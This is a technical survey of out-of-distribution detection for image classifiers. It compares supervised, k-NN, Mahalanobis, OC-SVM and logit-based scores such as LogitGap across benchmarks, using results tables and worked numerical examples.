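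The variety of outliers used for fitting probably helped too. For frontal chest X-rays, Cao and colleagues divided the unrelated images into 14 groups and drew three at random for fitting. When they drew more groups, the differences between the top four methods shrank quickly. This suggests the choice of detector matters less when a developer can collect many kinds of outliers.

On chest X-rays, no method recognised unseen diseases significantly better than chance, whether or not it had learned from outliers. The outliers used for fitting were X-rays of a held-out disease, so they were about as relevant as a developer could hope for.

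### Combining several scores

A supervised detector can also learn from the outputs of other detectors. *COOD* (Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues) used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to combine 19 scores for classifiers of plants and animals. On one large species dataset, with the threshold set to reject 1% of correctly classified ID images, the combination detected 83.3% of the outliers, compared with 54.3% for max-softmax. The test images were new, but they came from the same outlier collection as the training images, so the gain may include the same kind of overestimate that OD-test found.

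Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how large such overestimates are. They trained each detector twice and tested it on the same images both times. In one case the training outliers came from the same dataset as the test outliers, and in the other they came from all the benchmark's other outlier datasets. Their baseline, VarRatio, needs no outliers. It compares an input's distance to the nearest class mean with the variance of its distances to all the class means. These are the AUROCs, averaged over 11 networks for ImageNet and six network designs for CIFAR-100:

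| Detector | ImageNet, known outliers | ImageNet, unseen outliers | CIFAR-100, known outliers | CIFAR-100, unseen outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, nothing tuned | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Nearest distance and variance, one tuned constant | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| 13 scores, linear combination | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| 13 scores, small neural network | 0.934 | 0.898 | 0.876 | 0.798 |
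| All features, linear combination | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, the linear combination of all features beats VarRatio by almost 10 points on known outliers, but by only 2.5 points on unseen ones. On CIFAR-100, a gain of nearly 14 points on known outliers becomes a loss of 6 on unseen ones. Some learned combinations keep an advantage on unseen outliers, but results on known outliers are a poor guide to which ones.

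A linear detector does worse on new outliers because it learns the direction in which its training outliers differ from ID images, and new outliers may differ in another direction. Suppose two outlier sets both lie 3 standard deviations from the ID mean, in directions 60 degrees apart, and all three groups have the same round Gaussian shape. A detector trained on one set separates it from ID images with an AUROC of 0.98. The other set lies only 3 × cos 60° = 1.5 standard deviations away along the learned direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. If the directions were at right angles, the AUROC would be 0.5. Training on several sets moves the learned direction towards what they have in common, and Lee and Kang found that the overestimate kept shrinking as they added outlier datasets.

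### Why class identity transfers badly

Lee and Kang trained the same linear detector on an input's distances to all the class means, once in class order and once sorted by size, which hides which class each distance came from. The overestimate was larger with class order on every network, which is their most relevant finding for detectors on logits. Adding weights to a detector that used the same 13 scores mattered less. It raised the detector's result on known outliers but hardly changed its result on unseen ones.

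The CIFAR-100 WideResNet assigned most house numbers to a single class, so a detector trained on house numbers could learn to flag inputs near that class. This would catch many house numbers but help little with textures or faces.

This matters for logits because the main reason to fit a detector to the whole vector is to use the pattern across classes. Lee and Kang used distances in feature space, so their numbers don't apply directly to logits. But their results are a reason to doubt that the decision trees of Guarrera and colleagues, which separated known outliers using individual logits, would do as well on new outliers.

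k-NN and OC-SVM are less exposed to this problem, because outliers can influence them only through their settings. Tuning a single constant on the target outliers inflated AUROC by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. k-NN has three settings, but one combination had to serve all 19 outlier sets, so the inflation of its results was probably modest. Its lead over energy was modest too, though, and since that lead is in missed detections, subtracting an inflation measured in AUROC wouldn't be meaningful.

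Outlier labels don't always help much, even when they come from the test datasets. In *TriScore* (2026), a logistic combination fitted on half of each outlier set and tested on the other half reached a mean AUROC of 0.634 over four networks, barely above the 0.632 for a combination of three scores that used no outlier labels. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that combining several scores with truncated features beats existing post-hoc methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Combining scores may therefore help partly because different scores detect different kinds of outliers, which requires no training on outliers.

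### A learned detector that keeps part of its lead

The best recent case for supervised detectors comes from lung scans. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, trained a random forest on the features of a network that outlines lung tumours. The forest needs as few as 20 ID scans and 20 outliers. To test it on unseen outliers, they trained it on three of four outlier datasets and tested it on the remaining one. These are the missed detection rates in per cent:

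| Test outliers | Forest, known outliers | Forest, unseen outliers | Max-logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clots in the lung | 15.2 | 25.7 | 40.0 | 45.1 |
| Chest scans of COVID-negative patients | 25.5 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 58.5 |
| Kidney cancer | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.1 | 3.1 |
| Healthy pancreas | 0.0 | 0.2 | 30.9 | 2.8 |

The forest still clearly beats max-logit on three of the four sets. On COVID-negative scans, its lead disappears at this threshold, although its AUROC is still slightly higher (0.910 versus 0.893). The confidence intervals for that set overlap heavily, so the two are best treated as tied.

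Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan also combined forests trained on each of the four datasets and tested them on two others. The AUROC was 0.947 on COVID-positive scans, compared with 0.899 for max-logit, and 0.973 on breast cancer scans, compared with 0.943. The COVID-positive scans aren't entirely independent of the training data, because the COVID-negative training scans come from the same archive. The breast cancer scans are a cleaner test, but Mahalanobis reached 0.964 on them without training on any outliers, so training on outliers added little.

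This detector uses features from several depths of the network, while max-logit uses only the output, so the detector's lead over max-logit combines the benefit of learning from outliers with the benefit of richer input. Mahalanobis uses the same features as the detector, so comparing those two better isolates the effect of learning from outliers. That comparison suggests that training on other chest conditions helps with outliers that resemble lung cancer scans, and that kidney and pancreas scans are easy to detect with or without that training.

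### Rules for validation outliers

Benchmarks such as OpenOOD (Zhang et al.) now supply separate outliers for tuning. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* combines such outliers with 1,000 held-out ID images for CIFAR or 5,000 for ImageNet.

Tuning and test outliers can have different classes but still come from the same source. For CIFAR, both are Tiny ImageNet pictures, which could share traces of how they were collected and resized that a flexible detector might learn. Lee and Kang found no overestimate on either benchmark when they used the designated validation outliers to choose a single constant, but they warn against fitting anything larger and expecting the gain to last. On this evidence, separating the classes is good enough for choosing $k$ in a k-NN detector, but less clearly so for an OC-SVM, whose kernel can change the ranking completely.

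Mondal and colleagues found a similar difference when they tuned detectors on classes removed from the training data instead of outside outliers. When detectors had many parameters, this consistently worked better than tuning on random noise or deliberately distorted images, but all three methods did about equally well when detectors had few. Tuning on noise also requires choosing the noise strength, which affected the results considerably.

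Larger collections of outliers may reduce the problem. However, *AP-OOD* (2026), which uses additional outlier texts to train a distance-based detector for language models, notes that it is hard to find outliers that fully represent those met in use.

None of these studies chose settings for k-NN or OC-SVM on logits with one set of outliers and tested those settings on another. A researcher could do this with Guarrera and colleagues' data by repeating the search for settings with one outlier collection left out each time, then measuring the missed detections on that collection. The four PACS sets would have to be left out together, as would the four Office-Home sets, because the sets in each group share object categories.

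## Comparisons with settings fixed in advance

Fixing a detector's settings before the test also keeps test outliers from influencing it. With settings fixed in advance, k-NN on logits beat max-logit by a wide margin on handwritten digits but clearly lost to it on CIFAR-10. In recent benchmarks, k-NN on features has about the same average AUROC as max-logit, but it tends to do better on far outliers and worse on near ones.

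### k-NN on logits with few training images

In the most direct test, Raina and Schmah used a k-NN detector that measures the Euclidean distance from an input's logits to those of its $k$-th nearest training image, with $k = 5$ on MNIST and $k = 10$ on CIFAR-10. They report consistent results over a range of $k$, so the exact value probably matters little here.

For the digits, they trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST images, holding back a fifth of them for validation. The outliers were clothing pictures, Japanese characters, letters in various fonts, and Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. These are the average AUROCs over the four sets:

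| Training images | Classifier accuracy | Max-logit | k-NN on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2% | 0.414 | 0.860 |
| 1,000 | 88.3% | 0.504 | 0.854 |
| 5,000 | 97.0% | 0.761 | 0.922 |

With 1,000 training images, max-logit flagged 87% of the digits as outliers when set to catch 95% of the real outliers, while k-NN flagged 44%. But k-NN's lead in AUROC shrank from 0.45 to 0.16 as the training set grew from 500 to 5,000 images. The lead might be even smaller with all 60,000 MNIST training images.

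### When max-logit falls below chance

Max-logit had an AUROC of only 0.056 on Omniglot with the network trained on 500 digits. In about 94% of pairs, the unfamiliar character had a larger top logit than the digit. Reversing the sign of the score would have raised the AUROC to 0.944, but a developer would need to see the outliers to know to reverse it.

k-NN, which can also flag logits for being too large, reached 0.991 on the same network.

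Raina and Schmah say only that small training sets can produce overfitted networks that are confident even on outliers. That explains an AUROC near 0.5 better than one near zero, which requires outliers to get larger logits than digits. Brightness is one possible cause, though this is only a guess. The original Omniglot drawings have dark strokes on a white background, while MNIST digits are light on black. If nobody inverted the drawings, they would have many more bright pixels than the digits, which could produce larger activations and logits.

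With 1,000 training images, max-logit had an AUROC of 0.284 on Omniglot, but the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is high when the prediction is uncertain, reached 0.858. The gaps between the logits were therefore still informative, even though their overall level was misleading. With 500 images, entropy also failed, scoring an AUROC of 0.145.

Raina and Schmah also tested Bayesian neural networks, which give each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. They drew 500 sets of weights, averaged the resulting logit vectors for each image and applied the same detectors to the averages. Averaging can correct max-logit's ranking. Suppose two sets of weights give an outlier the logits (20, 0, 0) and (0, 20, 0), while both give a familiar image (12, 0, 0). The outlier has the larger top logit under either set alone, but its average is (10, 10, 0), so the familiar image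 has the larger top logit after averaging.

With 1,000 training digits, the Bayesian network raised max-logit's average AUROC from 0.504 to 0.935, but k-NN's only from 0.854 to 0.865. Max-logit also beat k-NN on the Bayesian networks trained on 500 and 5,000 digits. So k-NN's large win on digits seems to depend on the unreliable logits of ordinary networks trained on very little data. Averaging may not explain the whole change, since the Bayesian network was also more accurate (95.2% compared with 88.3%).

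### Max-logit wins on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Raina and Schmah took a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, that had already been trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They compared max-logit with plain k-NN and with a class-conditional k-NN score of their own. The AUROCs for the ordinary, non-Bayesian network were:

| Outliers | Max-logit | k-NN | Class-conditional k-NN |
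|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.914 | 0.825 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.828 | 0.780 | 0.832 |
| Places365 | 0.933 | 0.823 | 0.918 |
| Textures | 0.953 | 0.845 | 0.947 |
| Average | 0.907 | 0.818 | 0.903 |

Plain k-NN does worse on every set, by 5 to 11 points. The class-conditional score closes almost all of this gap. At the threshold that catches 95% of the outliers, it also flags slightly fewer familiar images than max-logit (an FPR95 of 31.7% compared with 33.3%).

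The class-conditional score adds two terms to the k-NN distance. Let $d(x)$ be the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example of any class, $d_c(x)$ the distance to the $k$-th nearest example of class $c$, and $c^*$ the class with the smallest $d_c(x)$. Then

$$S(x) = d(x) + d_{c^*}(x) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \ne c^*} d_c(x).$$

An input looks familiar if it is close to one class and far from the others. Raina and Schmah wanted the score to penalise both inputs that are far from all classes and inputs that are about equally close to several.

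The extra terms also change how the score responds to large logits. Take the earlier typical cat, dog and truck, with logits (10, −5, −5), (−5, 10, −5) and (−5, −5, 10), as the only stored examples, and set $k = 1$:

| New input | k-NN | Class-conditional k-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly weaker cat (8, −4, −4) | 2.4 | −14.2 |
| All logits zero (0, 0, 0) | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Doubled cat (20, −10, −10) | 12.2 | −7.9 |

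Plain k-NN gives the doubled cat the same score as an input with no evidence for any class. The doubled cat is far from the dog and the truck, so the class-conditional score rates it as much more familiar. The class-conditional score therefore somewhat favors large logits, as max-logit does, which probably explains much of its recovery on CIFAR-10. It can still flag extreme values, since a cat with five times the typical logits would score 29.8.

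On MNIST, the class-conditional score also beats plain k-NN with 1,000 training images (0.870 versus 0.854) and 5,000 (0.940 versus 0.922), but not with 500. On CIFAR-10, using the Bayesian network changes the scores little. Max-logit rises to 0.926 and class-conditional k-NN to 0.909, while plain k-NN falls slightly to 0.813.

### Why the tuned and preset results disagree

k-NN on logits beat max-logit on CIFAR-10 when Guarrera and colleagues tuned it on the test outliers. The two experiments differ in many ways:

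| | Preset k-NN | Tuned k-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Result against max-logit | Loses | Wins |
| Measure behind the result | AUROC | Missed detection rate |
| Positive class for FPR95 | OOD | ID |
| Distance | Euclidean | Bray–Curtis |
| $k$ | 10 | 4 or 15 |
| CIFAR-10 training images | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Network | ResNet-18, first trained on ImageNet | WideResNet and DenseNet |
| Outlier sets | 4 | 19 |

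The choice of outliers probably isn't the main reason the results differ, because both experiments include house numbers, Places365 and textures. On all three, the tuned detector beat energy with the WideResNet, while the preset detector lost to max-logit.

Storing fewer examples shouldn't matter much in itself either. If the logits fill all ten dimensions, storing a tenth as many examples increases the distance to the nearest neighbours by a factor of only $10^{1/10}$, or about 1.26. But a network trained on so few images may fit them much more closely than it fits new ones. New photographs of cats could then have noticeably different logits from the training cats, which would raise their k-NN out-of-distribution scores. Max-logit avoids this problem because it doesn't compare new images with training images.

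The distance metric is another likely cause, since a developer without test outliers would have little reason to choose Bray–Curtis. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to run both detectors on the same network and report both measures.

### Early evidence for features over predictions

In *Back to the Basics*, Kuan and Mueller (2022) compared scores that use a classifier's predicted probabilities with scores that use its features. They trained a ResNet-50 and a Swin Transformer, a network that relates patches of an image to one another, on five datasets. They then tested how well each network detected images from another of the five datasets, which gave 12 tests.

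Their k-NN score is the average cosine distance, which depends only on direction, from an image's features to those of its 10 nearest training images. A second score compares the image's predicted probabilities with the average prediction for its neighbours. Both appear below next to the entropy of the image's own prediction, which uses no neighbours:

| Network | ID data | Outliers | Entropy | Neighbour score on predictions | k-NN on features |
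|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.969 | 0.970 | 0.992 |
| Swin | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.957 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.939 |
| ResNet-50 | Roman numerals | MNIST | 0.924 | 0.911 | 1.000 |

The neighbour score on predictions does worse than entropy in the last three rows and better in the other nine tests, with an average gain over entropy of only 0.003 across all 12. k-NN on features beats both in every test, with an average gain of 0.037 over the neighbour score on predictions. So most of the improvement over entropy came from using features, and very little from adding neighbours to the predictions.

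When Kuan and Mueller appended the predicted probabilities to the feature vectors before searching for neighbours, the AUROC changed by about 0.001 at most. The features already contained almost everything useful in the predictions, which makes sense because the network computes the probabilities from the features.

These results probably overstate the advantage of features over logits. Softmax removes the overall level of the logits, and Kuan and Mueller didn't test max-logit or energy, which keep it. Their neighbour score also differs from the k-NN detector that Guarrera and colleagues used, which works on logits rather than predictions.

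The number of neighbours could also change the ranking. With the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, k-NN on features had an AUROC of 0.809 with 5 neighbours and 0.769 with 100, compared with 0.800 for entropy.

### Deep nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues established k-NN on features as a standard detector. They chose $k$ with a validation procedure from earlier work. On an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10, k-NN missed 29% of the outliers on average, while energy and Mahalanobis each missed 38%. It also had the highest AUROC, 0.946 compared with 0.931 for energy and 0.865 for Mahalanobis.

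Raina and Schmah used the same type of network but applied k-NN to logits. On the three outlier sets that both studies used, k-NN on features has an average AUROC 3 points above energy in Sun and colleagues' study, while k-NN on logits is 10 points below max-logit in Raina and Schmah's. Since energy and max-logit usually perform almost equally well, this suggests that features are a considerably better input for k-NN. But Sun and colleagues trained on ten times as many images, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the features.

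Their ImageNet result is more mixed. On an ordinary ResNet-50, k-NN missed 54.7% of the outliers and energy 58.4%, but energy had the better AUROC, 0.862 compared with 0.844. The lower miss rate comes entirely from one of the four outlier sets:

| Outliers | Missed by energy | Missed by k-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Nature photographs | 55.7% | 59.8% |
| SUN scenes | 59.3% | 68.9% |
| Places365 scenes | 64.9% | 78.2% |
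| Textures | 53.7% | 10.9% |

Without the textures, k-NN would miss 69% on average and energy 60%. The average over all four sets is therefore of little use for choosing a detector for an application where textures are unlikely.

How the network learns its features matters at least as much as the detector. When Sun and colleagues replaced the usual training with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, k-NN's miss rate fell from 29% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 55% to 38% on ImageNet. A developer can't get this gain by adding a detector to a finished classifier.

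### Rankings in recent benchmarks

Yang, Kim and Bahk compared the same detectors on five networks, including a vision transformer (ViT), which also processes images as patches. The table shows AUROCs averaged over eight outlier sets. The last column gives results for a Mahalanobis score that first divides each feature vector by its length.

| ID data | Network | Max-logit | Energy | k-NN on features | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalised |
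|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.815 | 0.663 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.808 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.822 | 0.820 | 0.795 | 0.636 | 0.839 |
| ImageNet | ViT | 0.804 | 0.793 | 0.778 | 0.772 | 0.848 |
| ImageNet | Swin | 0.852 | 0.840 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.902 |

On ImageNet, the ordinary Mahalanobis score used about 1% of the training images, while k-NN and normalised Mahalanobis used all of them. k-NN averages 0.811 over the five networks and max-logit averages 0.810, with k-NN ahead on three networks and behind on two. Normalised Mahalanobis averages 0.842 and beats max-logit on every network.

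k-NN on features wins on both CIFAR-100 networks, whereas k-NN on logits lost to max-logit on CIFAR-100 in the main comparison. More classes don't add dimensions to the features, so this fits the idea that the length of the logit vector was part of the problem there. The copied settings and overlapping classes in that comparison could also explain the difference.

**Near and far outliers.** For two of the networks, Yang, Kim and Bahk give the AUROC for each outlier set. Averaging their figures over near and far sets gives:

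| ID data and network | Outliers | Energy | k-NN | Mahalanobis, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Near | 0.798 | 0.792 | 0.732 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Far | 0.805 | 0.823 | 0.838 |
| ImageNet, Swin | Near | 0.821 | 0.779 | 0.880 |
| ImageNet, Swin | Far | 0.852 | 0.871 | 0.900 |

In the Swin rows, k-NN and Mahalanobis used only 1% of the training images. On both networks, energy does better than k-NN on near outliers and worse on far ones. This pattern doesn't hold for every detector that uses features, since normalised Mahalanobis is weak on CIFAR-100's near outliers but strong on ImageNet's.

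*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* reports a similar result for convolutional networks like ResNet, with energy and max-logit among the best scores on near outliers. With farther outliers and more classes, scores that use the geometry of the features become more competitive. On a fine-tuned ViT, neither group leads consistently, and the most reliable scores use gradients or the error in reconstructing features from their main directions of variation.

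The study provides indirect evidence on k-NN, because it tested a score that combines energy with similarity to neighbours but did not test plain k-NN. It also tuned settings on validation data and compared outliers only with correctly classified in-distribution (ID) images. This excludes misclassified ID images, which are the ID images a detector is most likely to flag as outliers.

**Combining two distances.** In *COMBOOD*, Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2024) also found Mahalanobis distance unsatisfactory on near outliers. In their tests, k-NN was more accurate than Mahalanobis on every OpenOOD dataset, near and far. Their detector adds a k-NN score on the last layer's features to a Mahalanobis score on the largest and smallest activations throughout the network.

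In the tests of Yang, Kim and Bahk, this combination averages 0.858 over the five networks when it can use all the training images, about 5 points more than max-logit. On CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-18, it scores 0.979 on house numbers, compared with 0.835 for energy, but on CIFAR-10 images, one of the near sets, it scores 0.763, below energy's 0.792.

Rajasekaran and colleagues add a constant to the covariance matrix to stabilise it. They chose a value of 1 after scoring a wide range of values on test sets, so their settings weren't entirely independent of test data.

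### Classifiers trained on one kind of image

CIFAR and ImageNet contain many kinds of pictures, but a deployed classifier may see only one kind, such as satellite images or tissue slides. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, tested detectors on eight collections of this type, including satellite, food and rock photographs. They withheld some classes of each collection from training to serve as near outliers, and used images from other collections as far outliers. With a ResNet-50, the average AUROCs were:

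| Detector | Far outliers | Withheld classes |
|---|---|---|
| Max-softmax | 0.810 | 0.730 |
| Energy | 0.817 | 0.729 |
| k-NN on features | 0.874 | 0.722 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.912 | 0.724 |

Using features helps a lot in detecting far outliers but doesn't help in detecting withheld classes. The results are nearly the same with a fine-tuned DINOv2, a transformer first trained on varied images without labels.

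Contrastive training was less useful here than it was for Sun and colleagues. After contrastive training, k-NN flagged 44% of familiar images when set to catch 95% of the far outliers, compared with 35% after ordinary training. For withheld classes, contrastive training lowered the figure from 70% to 65%. Training advice that holds for CIFAR-10 may therefore not hold for a narrower dataset.

Mahalanobis has a larger advantage on pathology slides. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an existing pathology network to summarise each slide as one vector, then trained a classifier to tell two types of lung cancer apart. On five outlier sets of brain, breast, colon and pancreatic cancers, the AUROC averaged 0.94 for Mahalanobis, 0.79 for both k-NN and max-logit, and 0.78 for energy.

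A classifier with two classes has only two logits, so max-logit and energy are computed from very little information. Access to features alone doesn't explain Mahalanobis's lead, because k-NN also uses features and does no better than max-logit. Mahalanobis may do better because it scales each direction by its normal variation. But Kahya and colleagues followed each detector's original implementation, and the original Mahalanobis detector had additions, such as combining several layers, that could account for part of the lead.

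The lead also depends on how the classifier represents a slide. When Kahya and colleagues built this representation from small patches of each slide, Mahalanobis averaged 0.72 over six outlier sets, energy 0.60 and k-NN 0.59. k-NN was especially uneven, scoring 0.71 on one set of pancreatic cancers, where energy scored 0.44, but only 0.43 on slides with a different stain, where energy scored 0.67.

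On other lung conditions, Mahalanobis with whole-slide summaries fell to between 0.72 and 0.80. It was still among the five best of the 40 existing detectors on average.

### Hubness

Hubs are the few stored examples that are nearest neighbours of unusually many points, and they occur only in spaces with many dimensions. A point can be the nearest neighbour of at most two others on a line, six in a plane (counting ties), and 196,560 in 24 dimensions. Real data stay far below these limits, but examples near the middle of a high-dimensional dataset can still be close to a large share of inputs, including outliers.

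Yang, Kim and Bahk blame hubness for k-NN's failures on the ViT. With about 1% of the ImageNet training images stored, its AUROC there was 0.448, so the outliers tended to be closer to the stored images than familiar test images were. The results for larger samples make hubness a less convincing explanation on its own:

| Share of training images stored | ResNet-50 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
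| 1% | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 |
| 10% | 0.733 | 0.370 | 0.714 |
| 100% | 0.795 | 0.778 | 0.859 |

On both transformers, storing ten times as many images made detection worse at first. An unsuitable $k$ might be part of the reason. If $k$ stays large while the stored set shrinks to about 13 images per class, most of the $k$ neighbours must come from other classes. Sun and colleagues, who reduced $k$ along with the stored set, did not see this loss on a ResNet-50.

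k-NN doesn't fail on every ViT either. On one fine-tuned for ImageNet, Sun and colleagues found that it missed 38% of the outliers on average, compared with 63% for Mahalanobis. Hubness should also be a smaller problem for k-NN on the logits of a ten-class classifier, because ten dimensions leave much less room for hubs than the ViT's 768 features.

### When the covariance fails

The Mahalanobis score can fail because it requires estimating a large covariance matrix. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so its covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. In their benchmark, Yang, Kim and Bahk estimated these entries from about 12,800 images, and the score's AUROC was only 0.636.

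More data may not be enough to fix this. Sun and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.555 for Mahalanobis on a ResNet-50 with a different set of outliers. Normalising the feature lengths seems to help more. It raised the AUROC from 0.636 to 0.825 in the benchmark of Yang, Kim and Bahk, without additional images.

A second problem arises when the network discards the relevant information. Yang, Kar and colleagues argue that a network trained on one kind of image need not keep features that all its classes share. A classifier of tissue types, for example, can separate its classes without representing the fact that every image shows tissue. Training therefore compresses the features into the few directions that separate the classes.

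They measure this compression with the effective rank of the covariance matrix. If $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance in the $i$-th main direction, the effective rank is

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i\Big).$$

Two directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 2, while two that split the variance 90% to 10% give 1.38. The effective rank was close to the number of classes on six of the eight collections. For the colon tissue images, it was about 5 in a space of 2,048 features.

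Mahalanobis distance should benefit from compression because it divides by the variance, which amplifies small deviations in directions where familiar images hardly vary. However, developers often add a constant $\lambda$ to the variances to keep the matrix inverse stable, and this limits the amplification. For example, if familiar images have a variance of 0.0001 in some direction and an outlier deviates by 0.05, the squared distance in that direction is 0.0025/0.0001 = 25. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it falls to about 0.25, which other variation can easily hide.

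The argument also applies to energy and max-softmax, because the last layer mainly uses the same few directions. It explains why all these detectors do worse than they could on narrow collections, but doesn't imply that logits are better. Mahalanobis and k-NN still beat energy on far outliers in these tests.

Fine-tuning DINOv2 on the classes removed information that helped detect far outliers, but it made near outliers easier to detect. Before fine-tuning, a Mahalanobis detector on the model's features flagged 1% of familiar images when set to catch 95% of far outliers. After fine-tuning, it flagged 22%. For near outliers, which came from withheld classes, the rate fell from 81% to 68%.

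### OC-SVM with preset settings

Sun and colleagues also tested an OC-SVM, with a Gaussian kernel, $\gamma = 1/512$ and $\nu = 0.5$, on features from their contrastive CIFAR-10 network. It missed 52% of the outliers and had an AUROC of 0.652, compared with 11% and 0.979 for k-NN on the same network.

These settings may have hurt the OC-SVM's performance. If it received feature vectors of length one, as k-NN did, the squared distance between two vectors was at most 4, and every kernel value lay between $e^{-4/512}$, or 0.992, and 1. Over such a narrow range the kernel is almost linear, so the score depends mainly on how closely an image's features align with a weighted average of the training features. A single average direction describes ten classes poorly. A larger $\gamma$ would have let the detector respond to each class separately.

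The test is therefore weak evidence against OC-SVMs in general, and even weaker evidence against the cubic kernel on logits that Guarrera and colleagues' search selected. Raina and Schmah tested k-NN on logits with preset settings, and Yang, Kim and Bahk compared 17 detectors, but neither study included an OC-SVM.

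## Fixed scores that use more of the logit vector

A formula can also use the rest of the logit vector without storing examples or being fitted to them. Max-logit uses only the largest logit and energy gives the others almost no weight, so researchers have tried formulas that weight them more heavily. The best of these usually catch a few more outliers per hundred than max-logit, with the clearest gains on classifiers with hundreds of classes. But they sort the logits first, so their scores don't depend on which class came second.

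### LogitGap

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that familiar images tend to have a higher largest logit than outliers and lower logits for the other classes. Their score, LogitGap, combines the two differences. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as $z_{(1)} \ge \dots \ge z_{(K)}$, it is

$$S_{\text{LogitGap}} = -\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}\big(z_{(1)} - z_{(j)}\big).$$

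Setting $N = K$ uses every logit, and a smaller $N$ drops the lowest ones.

Suppose a classifier's logits are for cats, dogs, trucks, ships and frogs, in that order. Input C has logits (10, 4, −4, −5, −5) and input D has (10, 4, 3, 2, 1). Max-logit is 10 for both. Energy is −10.0025 for C and −10.0038 for D, so it rates D as very slightly more familiar. The average gap is 12.5 for C and 7.5 for D, so LogitGap rates D as clearly less familiar. With $N = 2$, both gaps are 6.

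When $N = K$, LogitGap ranks inputs by how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit. A softmax at very high temperature gives the same ranking, so this version is close to ODIN without the change to the pixels. CLIP classifies an image by its similarity to each class name, and these similarities lie between −1 and 1, so even an ordinary softmax is nearly flat, as it would be at high temperature. Consistent with this, missed detection rates with CLIP on three outlier sets for ImageNet differ by at most 0.1 points between LogitGap with nearly all the logits and the top softmax probability. Any real advantage over softmax on CLIP must therefore come from dropping low logits.

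Liang and colleagues also state a theorem that LogitGap never misses more outliers than the top softmax probability if the logits lie between −1 and 1 and the softmax temperature is above $2(K-1)$. A small example contradicts this, so support for LogitGap has to come from its measured results. Suppose every familiar image has logits (0.50, −0.25, −0.25) and every outlier has (0.51, 0.29, −0.80). The average gap is 0.750 for familiar images and 0.765 for outliers, so a threshold that accepts the familiar images also accepts every outlier. At a temperature of 5, above the required 4, the top softmax probability is 0.3675 for familiar images and 0.3668 for outliers, so a threshold between these values accepts every familiar image and rejects every outlier.

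### How many logits to keep

Liang and colleagues choose $N$ in two ways. The simple rule keeps 20% of the logits when there are many classes and 50% when there are ten or twenty. The adaptive rule uses 100 familiar images and 100 artificial outliers, each made by mixing the features of two images and, for larger datasets, adding noise. It sets $N$ to the value for which the average of the logits ranked 2 to $N$ differs most between the two groups. For ImageNet this gives $N = 88$, compared with 200 under the simple rule.

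Using more logits helps at first and then hurts. These are the percentages of outliers missed with a CLIP model and ImageNet as ID data:

| Outliers | $N$ about 100 | $N$ about 200 | $N$ about 400 | Nearly all logits | Max-logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 77.3 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| ImageNet-O | 71.9 | 72.5 | 73.4 | 75.9 | 77.2 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 75.5 | 76.4 | 77.6 | 81.0 | 75.9 |

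LogitGap does worse than max-logit on two of the three sets when it uses nearly all the logits. Liang and colleagues argue that the extra logits mostly add noise, because classes unrelated to an image get low logits whether or not the image is familiar.

The adaptive rule compares average scores, not their spread, so it may not find the best $N$. When given real NINCO images instead of artificial outliers, it chose $N = 100$, although about 400 would have lowered the missed detection rate by nearly one percentage point. Using artificial outliers did little harm, since replacing them with real ones changed that rate by less than half a point on each set.

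### LogitGap against max-logit and energy

Liang and colleagues tested LogitGap on ordinary classifiers and on CLIP. The average percentages of outliers missed were:

| ID data | Network | Max-softmax | Max-logit | Energy | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 37.2 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 34.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 57.4 | 56.3 | – | 55.4 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 49.1 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 47.6 |
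| ImageNet-100 | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 49.9 | 46.7 | 52.5 | 44.2 |
| ImageNet | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 81.6 | 75.2 |
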